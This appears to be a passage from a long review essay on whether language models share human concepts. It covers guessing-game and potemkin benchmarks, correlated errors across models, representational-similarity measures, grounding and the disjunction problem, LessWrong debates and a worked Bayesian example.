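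The researchers collected about 1,000 rounds in each of four languages and had seven language models play the guesser, with the clues given in words. People solved 92% of the English rounds and about 94% of those in French, Dutch and Spanish. The best model solved 35% of the English rounds, or 39% after the researchers removed rounds with incomplete clues. No model solved more than 34% in any other language.

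The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest. In this version of the test, the models had ten guesses, while people could guess without limit. People solved only 63% of rounds within ten guesses. A game can also have several guessers, so groups may have achieved some of the human successes. Six of the seven models had to reply in at most ten word fragments, which left no room for reasoning. The seventh could reason, but sometimes reached its limit before answering. Synonyms of the right answer counted as wrong.

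The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative than how often they failed. In rounds that both people and a model solved, the model usually needed fewer guesses. But when a model's first idea was wrong, it tended to get stuck, whereas people reinterpreted the clues. Models often repeated a guess that the prompt listed as wrong, and some guessed things that weren't buildings when the main clue was "building", mistakes that few people would make. Models scored lower when they saw the clues step by step along with people's wrong guesses, although this is closer to how people play.

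Gevers and Daelemans also checked whether people and models solved the same rounds, and found correlations between 0.05 and 0.14. People found so few concepts hard that this comparison can't show much about which ones they find hard, so the low correlations are weak evidence that models find different ones hard. When people solve 92% of rounds and a model solves 28%, a round-by-round correlation can't exceed about 0.19, even if the model never solves a round that people missed. The highest observed correlation is about three quarters of that maximum.

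The game has better human data than the potemkin benchmark but is a less direct test of concepts. A model that fails to guess the Eiffel Tower from a flag and some metal probably has the concept of the Eiffel Tower. It lacks the ability to work out what another player meant, or to give up on a bad idea.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the potemkin benchmark with human participants. It also appears not to have been repeated with models from 2026, so its rates may not describe current models. Related tests suggest that some of these failures have become rarer. On Mancoridis and Hitzig's consistency scale, the models in the potemkin paper averaged 0.78, while the newer models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example of their own. The two studies used different concepts and prompts, so this comparison is approximate. The improvement did not extend to lists of examples.

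Performance on theory of mind tasks shows a similar trend. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested models on standard stories with small alterations that change the right answer or distract from it. Recent models did better on these than GPT-3 had, and a version of Claude that reasoned before answering did significantly better than the same model without reasoning. Two of the altered tasks remained particularly hard. On another test, models sometimes mistook a question about what a character believed for one about what was true.

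Chlapanis and colleagues found the clearest failure that persists in models from 2026. When they let models choose which properties of abstract nouns to mention, the models mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. A study that counted only totals would have missed this difference.

The researchers then looked inside Google's open Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Some features tracked human ratings on scales such as how social a word is. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these features, the model mentioned more properties of that type. This shows that the model contained the information and that it could affect what the model wrote.

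### Errors that models share

The models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested were more like one another than like people, and studies of multiple-choice tests have found similar agreement between models on a larger scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly.

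| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The models' agreement was 34 to 40% of the way from chance to complete agreement. Pairs from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards, as did pairs with the same architecture where this was known. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for these factors.

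Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise only because strong models make most of their mistakes on hard questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

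Later studies find shared errors in current models too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies judged which of two replies was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different Gemini models (0.40). *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on two sets of questions. All 15 failed on 16 of the 480 questions in one set and 6 of the 200 in the other, about 3% of each. A standard statistical model based on how strongly pairs of models agree predicted that all 15 would fail on 0.1% and 0.5%. Some of these failures may not be shared misconceptions, because a wrong answer key would also make every model seem to fail.

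Taking a majority vote among models doesn't remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models erred, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model grades another. The grader overrates weaker models because it accepts mistakes it would have made itself. An automatic search for non-human failures that uses a model as the grader will therefore tend to miss the failures the grader shares.

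These results matter for the convergence argument because they show that models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. For example, two models built by different companies might converge on the same wrong definition of a legal term, one that a person who understands the term would not choose. The theory that many tasks leave room for only one good representation predicts that models will agree on right answers, but it explains less well why they would agree on wrong ones. Similar training text and methods could produce both kinds of agreement.

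Shared errors alone don't show that the models have converged on something alien. Exam writers choose wrong options that will tempt students, so if the models all choose the wrong option that most students choose, they have reached a common human misunderstanding. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that accounts for tempting options, but it estimates how tempting each one is from other models' answers. Deciding whether an error is human would require people's answers, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues compare the models' wrong choices on these exams with people's.

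A few comparisons do include people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model to forecast 568 events, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts. Nearly everyone errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, so the correlation depends partly on the events, and a fair comparison needs people and models to forecast the same ones. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues quote, found that language models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's.

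Image classifiers trained on more data, by contrast, may make mistakes more like people's. In 2021 work cited by Goel and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues compared classifiers with people image by image and found early signs of this.

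## Whether alike representations imply alike behaviour or meaning

Similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour, so the evidence of convergence and the evidence of non-human failure can both be right. A network small enough to write on one line shows why there is no such guarantee.

### The same activity with opposite answers

Take a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear step:

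output = W₂ W₁ x

Suppose a network turns an input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. Suppose a second network has the same W₁ but every sign in W₂ reversed. Each input produces the same hidden activity in both networks, so RSA, CKA and the neighbour score are all 1. But the outputs have opposite signs, so if a positive output means "haiku" and a negative one means "not haiku", the networks disagree about every poem.

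It is just as easy to keep the answers and change the representation. Choose any invertible table A, replace W₁ with AW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂A⁻¹:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output is the same for every input, but the hidden activity has changed from h to Ah.

Rescaling hidden units can drastically lower similarity scores. Suppose a network's inputs are a large dog, a small dog, a large chair and a small chair. One hidden unit is +1 for dogs and −1 for chairs, and the other is +1 for large things and −1 for small ones. Network P is a version that multiplies the dog-or-chair unit by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. Network Q does the same to the size unit. The large dog's nearest neighbour is the small dog in P and the large chair in Q. The neighbour score at k = 1 is 0 and CKA is about 0.02, yet P and Q give identical answers. A linear map would still predict either network's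 activity perfectly from the other's.

### Why trained networks often agree anyway

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every pair of weight matrices with which a two-layer linear network can solve a task as well as possible. The hidden layer only has to keep the information the output weights need, so many solutions, which they call task-agnostic, can arrange the inputs in almost any way. In one example, the network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy, and they found an optimal solution in which the items' hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant.

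Other solutions keep either the weights or the hidden activity and output weights as small as possible. In these task-specific solutions, the training data determine how similarly the network represents each pair of inputs, and only the rotation of the whole arrangement can vary.

The researchers then let networks drift among equally good solutions and tested how well one network's hidden activity linearly predicted another's. Pairs that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs that computed different ones, and the type of solution mattered more. Task-agnostic networks predicted others well because they kept information that the task didn't need. Task-specific networks had discarded that information, so they predicted task-agnostic ones worst. Brain scores may have the same weakness, because they hardly penalise a model for surplus features.

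Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave stable results only between task-specific networks. Even among these, two networks that computed the same function could score below 1 if one had minimised its weights and the other its activity.

If representations are this free, it needs explaining why trained networks so often resemble each other. Braun and colleagues show that, in linear networks, neither accuracy on new inputs nor resistance to noisy inputs forces a task-specific solution. Resistance to noise in the weights does. The hidden activity multiplies any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so with suitably scaled noise the expected damage grows with

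‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds all the inputs. In the example of the dogs and chairs, take a unit whose activity is 1 or −1 for each of the four inputs and whose single outgoing weight is 1. It contributes 4 + 1 = 5 to this sum. Multiplying the activity by ten and cutting the weight to 0.1 increases the contribution to about 400. Minimising the sum leaves a single arrangement, apart from rotations.

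Ordinary training also often favours small weights. Networks may therefore converge partly because they share this training pressure, which is close to the preference for simple solutions that Huh and colleagues suggested. The likeness is still real, because task-specific representations reflect the structure of the task, but it comes from the task and the training pressure together.

Non-linear networks can also give the same outputs with different internal representations. Braun and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. It still gave every training image the same label as before. The alteration took deliberate optimisation, so the experiment shows that such representations are possible, but not that training usually produces them.

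### The same picture from an orderly and a disorderly network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies a more realistic case, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so one picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. Each hidden unit's activity can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

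One line of breeding had produced a network that drew a skull. The researchers trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. It did so almost perfectly, but the two networks were very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network built the two sides from a patchwork, with no symmetry until the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

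Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes one regularity separately in several places, and entangled, because features that should vary independently affect each other. Looking only at individual units could be misleading, since a suitable A can make an orderly layer look scrambled, as the linear example shows. But the trained network also looked disordered when the researchers examined the layers' main directions of variation and when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the units.

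That answers the objection for the skull image, but a network trained on a single picture is very different from a language model. Picbreeder's networks also grew gradually from small ones under human selection, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of growth and selection.

The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it had separate mechanisms for adding, although a single unreliable mechanism could also work better with some words than others. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have had one unified concept of addition, or several fragments that together covered more cases, and correct answers alone can't show which.

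Fracture could lead a model to use a concept inconsistently. A model that counted syllables one way when judging haiku and another way when writing them could define and recognise a haiku but fail to produce one. No one has shown that potemkins arise like this, but fracture would explain them, as well as how a model could pass every test of a concept and still go wrong after a small change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data yet disagree once somebody intervenes.

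### What similar representations do guarantee

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This seems to conflict with the example of the network whose answers flipped when W₂ changed sign.

The conflict disappears once the terms are clear. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, and let Y be the right answer in some task. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations functionally similar for that task if

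I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

The first term is the information about the answer Y that Z₂ adds to Z₁, and the second is the information about Y that Z₁ adds to Z₂. When both are zero, neither representation contains information about Y that the other lacks. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input X in place of Y. Because the input determines the right answer, representations that contain the same information about the input must also contain the same information about every answer it determines.

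A representation may contain information that is too hard to extract. The paper therefore extends the result to *usable* information, meaning information that a limited family of functions, such as linear maps, can extract. The guarantee still holds under some conditions on the family.

One study tested whether similar representations function alike by stitching networks together, using 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained map, and the score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the second network's own accuracy. When two layers could almost perfectly reconstruct each other, stitching almost always preserved more than 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs also stitched well despite low representational similarity, because networks can discard different details that the task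 doesn't need. All the classifiers were trained on labels, and none were transformers.

The guarantee concerns what the best possible readout could extract, but a network's answers depend on the readout it has. The two networks with opposite signs pass the test because either one's hidden layer would work perfectly with the other's output weights, yet they disagree about every poem. Similar representations make the same information available but do not determine how a system uses it. Likewise, GPT-4o could use information about rhyme to reject its own line without having used it to write a better one.

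The guarantee also requires near-complete similarity, so we can infer little from it when the neighbour score is 0.16, the highest that Huh and colleagues found between image and language models. It covers only the kinds of input compared, so two systems could match on every photograph and still differ on a metamer.

### Whether two networks use the same procedure

Two networks can give the same answers by different procedures. One might check whether a poem is a haiku by counting syllables, and another by looking the poem up in a list. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks use the same procedure without first working out what that procedure is.

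A single comparison could mislead, because the same procedure can produce many different patterns of activity. Sun and Toneva therefore make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its answers. They test whether a variant's representations are closer to those of its original or those of the other network, using a distance based on linear prediction in both directions. Congruity is 1 if the other network is closer about half the time, which means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks, and 0 if the original is always closer.

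The researchers checked this on a task with known procedures, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate. Those with the same procedure had high congruity with each other. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

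They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families complete such sentences by different mechanisms. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though a couple of pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high.

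This is better evidence of a shared procedure than one similarity score is. But it can't replace other research into how models work, because the variants are valid only if the researchers already know which parts matter for the task. Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far two procedures can differ, given how similar their representations are. These limits are loose when one procedure allows very different patterns of activity, so similarity is the weakest evidence about procedure in those cases.

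### Whether structure can fix meaning

Even a shared procedure does not settle what the representations are about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates this with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. That person can trace each word to other words, but never to a thing in the world. The paper distinguishes relational grounding, which links representations to each other, from referential grounding, which links a representation to what it is about.

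Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that structural matches are too easy to find to establish what a model's states represent. Even if the states for colour words are arranged as the colours are, that match doesn't show that they represent the colours. The worry goes back at least to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. If wolf, dog, chair and stool are at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, reversing the labels puts stool at 0 and wolf at 11 but leaves every distance between two items the same. The distances alone therefore can't determine whether the state at 0 is about wolves or stools.

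Larger and less regular structures leave fewer alternatives. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) cites work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched pictures to words using only the relations within each set. With ten classes, they could check every possible pairing and got up to 100% of the matches right. A more scalable method put 51.1% of pictures in the right class, compared with 10% by chance. Relations can therefore determine much of the pairing between words and pictures. But the pairing establishes what the words are about only if something else has already established what the pictures are about.

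### The objection that the measures are purely relational

Two philosophical replies to the Platonic hypothesis build on this difficulty. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that models are converging but argues that the mathematics is purely relational. The mathematics compares tables of similarities, and ideal learners converge on a statistic about which things occur together in the data. The paper treats Plato's forms as optional. It offers a reading based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which categories are useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances. On this view, models converge on how people currently use words and pictures, which changes over time.

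The best answer is that the world can still cause relational structure. Ramidi and Scharp quote the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who points out that someone describing a hiking trip will probably mention mountains, trails and camping. These words occur together because the things they name occur together, at least in people's experience. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that people's practice of referring to things leaves relational traces in language, which training turns into numerical relations.

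This answer supports only part of the Platonic claim. Ramidi and Scharp themselves reject the idea that shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. "Dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, including words for serpent and monster, though dragons do not exist. But the objection barely weakens the claim that models share *human* concepts. If the structure comes from human practice, a model that has learned it has learned something about how people relate their concepts.

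### The disjunction problem

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises an objection that applies to human concepts too. Suppose a state in some system becomes active whenever there is a dog, and also when there is a horse in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or dimly lit horse" and always be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Finding a matching state in another model doesn't settle which interpretation is correct, because the two states would match equally well under either one.

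Landau and Keren suggest that Gröger and colleagues' work on chance similarity shows the practical consequences, but that work addresses a different problem. Shuffling the inputs removes similarity due to chance, but two models that both mistook dimly lit horses for dogs would still pass the test easily.

The disjunction problem also affects the evidence from failures. When the classifier that learned to associate "wolf" with snow is shown a dog in a snowy field, it wrongly labels the dog a wolf. Its internal state is mistaken if it represents wolves but accurate if it represents snow, in which case the classifier never had the concept of a wolf to misapply.

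The most promising answer is that a state's meaning depends on what the state is for. Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a match between a system's states and the world gives those states their content only if the system uses the match and depends on it to succeed. A frog snaps at small, dark, flying things, but the habit survived because most of them were flies, so the frog makes a mistake when it swallows something else. Landau and Keren also recommend this approach and accept that learning can supply the relevant history in place of evolution.

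For language models, the answer depends on training. Training a model to predict the next word rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would still be the right answer for a system whose task is to predict text, but the wrong one for a system whose task is to state facts. Williams argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide further training, can give a model the task of stating facts, because people rate false answers lower. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion, and add that a model needs neither images nor a body to be grounded in this way.

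But raters can reward only what seems true to them. If they share a misconception, training will reinforce it, and it is again unclear whether the model has learned "true" or "acceptable to the raters".

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on its match with the world or its match with the statistics of language, since the two sometimes differ. For example, Australia may appear in text more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could shift the arrangement of a model's internal representations towards the real capitals or towards the common word pairings, and see which change improves its performance more on the task it was trained for.

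Existing experiments partly answer this question. Merullo and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's activity could change its answer from a country to that country's capital, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Such relations between states can therefore affect what a model writes. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) pushed models' representations of cities away from the cities' real coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the country each city was in. The researchers did not similarly disrupt the representations' match with word statistics, so the models could have been relying on either that match or the match with real coordinates.

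## Which evidence should count for more

People on the forum LessWrong have used much of the same evidence to argue about whether language models are "alien". In 2023 a member who writes as Max H set out one side in *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*. Its central claim is that a system can predict something well without working anything like the thing it predicts. For example, a person can work out what a short computer program will print without translating each line into machine instructions, as the computer does. Similarly, a language model could predict what people write without thinking as they do.

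In one of the post's thought experiments, aliens train a transformer on the text of their own internet. Max H asks whether this model would be more like the aliens or more like models trained on human text. If it would be more like the other models, then a model can write like the aliens and still work quite unlike them. Max H doesn't insist on an answer, and allows that brains, aliens and both kinds of model might all work in much the same way.

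Max H doesn't give human-like mistakes much weight as evidence either. There are many ways to get something wrong, so two systems of similar ability can make similar mistakes for unrelated reasons.

Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea replied that a lot of evidence suggests the models' semantics are quite similar to people's, though not identical. Another reader had looked at one or two papers of this kind and found them very weak. Cirstea then listed 15 papers, mostly comparisons of language models with brain recordings, plus an unpublished result on model size. Cirstea did not think any single paper was conclusive, and relied on the combined evidence from dozens of studies with different methods.

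Max H answered that these papers compare models with the parts of the brain that process language, whereas the post was about human cognition as a whole. This distinction is well supported. Mahowald and colleagues describe people who have lost nearly all their language, usually after a stroke, yet can still play chess, do arithmetic and cope with complex social situations. But the language regions also help process word meanings, so a match there could still be evidence about concepts. Max H's answer therefore defends the claim about cognition in general better than it rebuts Cirstea's narrower claim about semantics.

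Jacob Cannell goes further than Cirstea and argues in *contra yudkowsky on ai doom* that language models are not alien at all. Cannell disputes an assumption attributed to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that human minds occupy a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds and that AI designs will land more or less at random in that space. On Cannell's account, language models learn from much the same data as the brain's language areas, with a similar objective, and so arrive at similar representations. Training one network on another's output is also a standard way to copy it, and language models are trained on text, which human brains produce. Cannell doesn't conclude that such models are safe, since people can share a picture of the world and still fight each other.

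The same data and the same objective don't guarantee the same representations, though. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from human text by simulating whole worlds, which no person does. Cannell's claim therefore depends on what comparisons of models and brains find.

Participants in a separate discussion, *What is the best argument that LLMs are shoggoths?*, tried to make "alien" more precise. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.) One participant imagined having full access to the cognition of every living person and language model, and sorting it into clusters. The participant expected people to form one cluster and models another, because they differ in many ways, from bodily senses to the amount of text they take in. The participant thought the likeliest alternative was a division by language, which would group English speakers with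 mostly English models, but this would reflect only "what concepts are used internally" and not goals or architecture. On this account, a model could be alien in most respects and still share human concepts.

### The argument from convergence

Cirstea and Cannell argue informally, but the case for shared concepts has four steps:

1. Models become more alike as they become more capable.
2. Their representations also match human data, both brain recordings and judgements of similarity.
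3. The best explanation is that capable learners find the same structure, and that people have found it too.
4. Systems that share this structure share the concepts that belong to it.

The evidence for step 1 depends on the measure. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for chance removed much of the growth in global measures but not in the neighbour score, and Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models mostly did not follow the trend. A defender can reply that models may already be alike enough, whether or not they are still converging. That reply supports the conclusion only if models are alike because they have learned the right structure, in which case they should be most alike when they succeed.

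*Convergence Without Understanding* tested this with 14 language models and 800 problems. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four of them solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The neighbour score differed in the same direction. Pairs of models were also more alike when both were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897). The difference between hard and easy problems was clear for questions about science and common misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones). The paper suggests, only as an after-the-fact explanation, that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike.

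These CKA scores aren't corrected for chance and are probably too high throughout. That should inflate both groups' scores about equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The result makes it hard to use step 1 to support step 3, except perhaps in mathematics.

For step 2, nobody disputes that models predict human data better than chance, but people disagree about why. Sentence length and position account for much of the success with brain recordings, but they can't explain why LLaMA3-70B's similarities predicted people's odd-one-out choices well enough to close more than half of the gap between chance and the noise ceiling. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) gives a reason why such matches are unsurprising. Language models learn from text that human brains produced, so fitting a model to brain data relates a compressed record of human meanings to the same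 meanings in a brain. A defender of shared concepts can accept all of this, because people also get most of their concepts from other people and still share them.

The origin of the match does matter for step 3. Overlapping training data, a preference for small weights and people's choice of what to photograph could each make models alike, even if there is no structure that all capable learners find. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence also fits the more modest claim that models trained on a lot of data develop similar useful structures. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many models could share a representation that humans cannot interpret, so agreement between models need not extend to people.

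A defender could drop step 3 and argue only that models learn human concepts because they learn from human text. This argument is more secure, but it predicts less. If every capable learner finds the same concepts, a model should agree with people even about cases nobody has written about. There is less reason to expect that agreement if the model got its concepts from human text.

The alien-trained model would help decide between these explanations. If it grouped rocks, rivers and animals as human-trained models do, human text could not be the reason. The nearest real substitutes are the models of molecules and materials, and their results did not support step 3 on unfamiliar molecules, where support mattered most.

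Two networks can have identical representations and give opposite answers, which is a problem for step 4. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports something similar in real models. The researchers split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models seem to process a problem similarly at first but produce their answers differently.

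The paper also claims that models share information about correctness without using it, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A classifier trained on one model's activity correctly predicted whether another model would be right in 66% of cases, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct in 62.9%. Deleting the relevant activity changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, perhaps because the classifier had found very little information to delete.

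Someone who thinks that a concept consists mostly of its relations to other concepts can defend step 4 by saying that shared relations are enough for sharing a concept, and that using the concept well is a further skill. This defence is consistent, but it supports only one sense of "sharing a concept", and only to the extent that the relations match.

### The argument from failure

This argument is shorter:

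1. A model produces a pattern of answers that nobody who has a certain concept produces.
2. Having the concept excludes that pattern.
3. Therefore, the model does not have the concept.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first premise is a claim about people, and testing it requires comparing people and models under the same conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a case where the conditions determined the result. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences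 with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

Researchers can also set the human standard too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to grammar tests, where a model may need a near-perfect score to count as competent, while researchers dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

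Some failures still count as evidence despite this objection. The metamer tests used the same images for people and models, and people could not recognise images that a model treated as a dog. In the game Concept, models repeated guesses that the prompt had just listed as wrong. For the potemkin benchmark, the first premise is still a plausible guess, because nobody has given people the same questions.

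The second premise depends on what it means to have a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues write that potemkins reveal ways of understanding that humans, "by construction, cannot exhibit". This is true by definition in their framework, but the definition doesn't allow for someone who has a concept but sometimes misapplies it. If having a concept is instead an ability that other things can interfere with, the premise has to be weakened with "probably", and the argument no longer proves its conclusion.

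Millière and Rathkopf distinguish competence, what a system can compute under ideal conditions, from performance, how well it actually does. They identify three things that can make a competent language model fail. First, the task may demand an unrelated skill. Models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", than when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to each. Second, the model may have too little computation for one answer. In one experiment, a model was told that somebody had to buy larger jars and had to decide whether the jars or the glow sticks were "too big". It favoured the wrong answer after a few internal steps and the right one after more. Third, another process may interfere. A small network can learn a general method for a kind of addition and still give wrong answers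 because memorised answers interfere with that method.

The discussion about shoggoths shows how hard this distinction is to apply. One participant suspected that models' arithmetic errors don't match any stage of human development, because a child who can add three-digit numbers is usually fairly good at adding five-digit ones. Another replied that models receive numbers in chunks instead of digit by digit, which makes addition harder for reasons unrelated to understanding it. The answer was that this still gives no reason to think the model adds as people do.

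Both sides have a point, but the last answer addresses a different question. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method must be human to count as real competence. A network that uses a general but unfamiliar method to add is still able to add. It would also sort sums as people do, and so share the concept of addition in at least that sense.

However, an interfering factor explains a model's failure only if the failure goes away when the factor is removed. Without that test, every failure could be excused and none could count against a model. For example, when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, models got worse at letter puzzles such as working out what follows from "ABC becomes ABE". Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If they are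 right, a model with such a tool should recover.

The evidence is mixed on whether spelling fragments or too little computation can explain potemkins. Spelling fragments might explain a bad rhyme, but not a misjudged case of the sunk cost fallacy. Too little computation doesn't seem to explain everything either, because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, got about half of the editing questions wrong.

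### How each side selects its evidence

Researchers looking for similarity often report only the best-matching pair of layers, and Gröger and colleagues showed that this inflates scores. Selection also happens across studies. *MindSet* (2024), which presents psychological tests for image models, describes a strong bias in the field towards looking for similarities between networks and people and playing down the differences.

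Researchers who look for failures also search through many inputs, either by writing many prompts and publishing the striking ones or by adjusting an image over thousands of steps until a model gets it wrong. If a system has a concept but still gets 1% of questions wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 500 questions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A system that lacks the concept and gets 20% wrong is almost certain to make at least one mistake, so finding one hardly distinguishes the two systems. Finding 100 would distinguish them very well.

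The potemkin benchmark avoids the worst of this problem because it reports how often models fail, though its results still depend on which concepts and tasks were chosen. But the rhyme example that made it famous is still open to the problem. Gröger and colleagues correct for the search over layers by running the same search on shuffled data. The equivalent check for failures would be to run the same search on people who have the concept and see how strange their worst answers are. This is feasible for prompts but not for metamers, because nobody can make metamers for a living brain.

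Another safeguard is to check whether people and models make errors on the same items. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) recommends this for image models and notes that it is a much stricter test than comparing overall accuracy. It leaves less room for selecting evidence, because every item counts, whether or not it makes the model look human.

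### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model shares some human concept, and starts from even odds. The model's representations match brain recordings, but the model also fails in a way humans don't. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Finding | Probability if the concept is shared | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
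| Brain match | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Non-human failure | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Brain match that survives controls | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 |

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratios gives the new odds:

1 × 1.19 × 0.2 ≈ 0.24, which is a probability of 0.24/1.24, or about 0.19

The match is very likely if the model shares the concept, but it is almost as likely if the model doesn't, so it barely changes the odds. Now suppose that the match survives controls for sentence length, position and similar features, and that a model without the concept would pass only 20% of the time:

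1 × 4.75 × 0.2 = 0.95, which is a probability of 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49

The two findings now almost cancel out. The failure is the same, but a better control has changed the researcher's conclusion from "probably not" to "no idea".

Keeping the 0.95 in the second calculation is generous, because strict controls make a test harder for everyone to pass. If they also cut the 0.95 to 0.5, the final probability is only 0.33. Jia's audit suggests that both numbers can fall. Before the controls, 1,224 of its 2,304 comparisons of activity profiles were positive, little more than the half expected from symmetrical noise. After the controls, no language model passed, but the comparison between different people's brains also failed in one dataset.

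Multiplying the ratios assumes that the match and the failure are independent, both among models that share the concept and among models that don't. They aren't independent if size makes a model both match brains better and fail less often. With the same probabilities from the table, the final probability could then be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first calculation and from 0.2 to 1 in the second, depending on how the two findings are related. It would be 1 if models without the concept never showed both a controlled match and a failure, because seeing both would then rule out such models.

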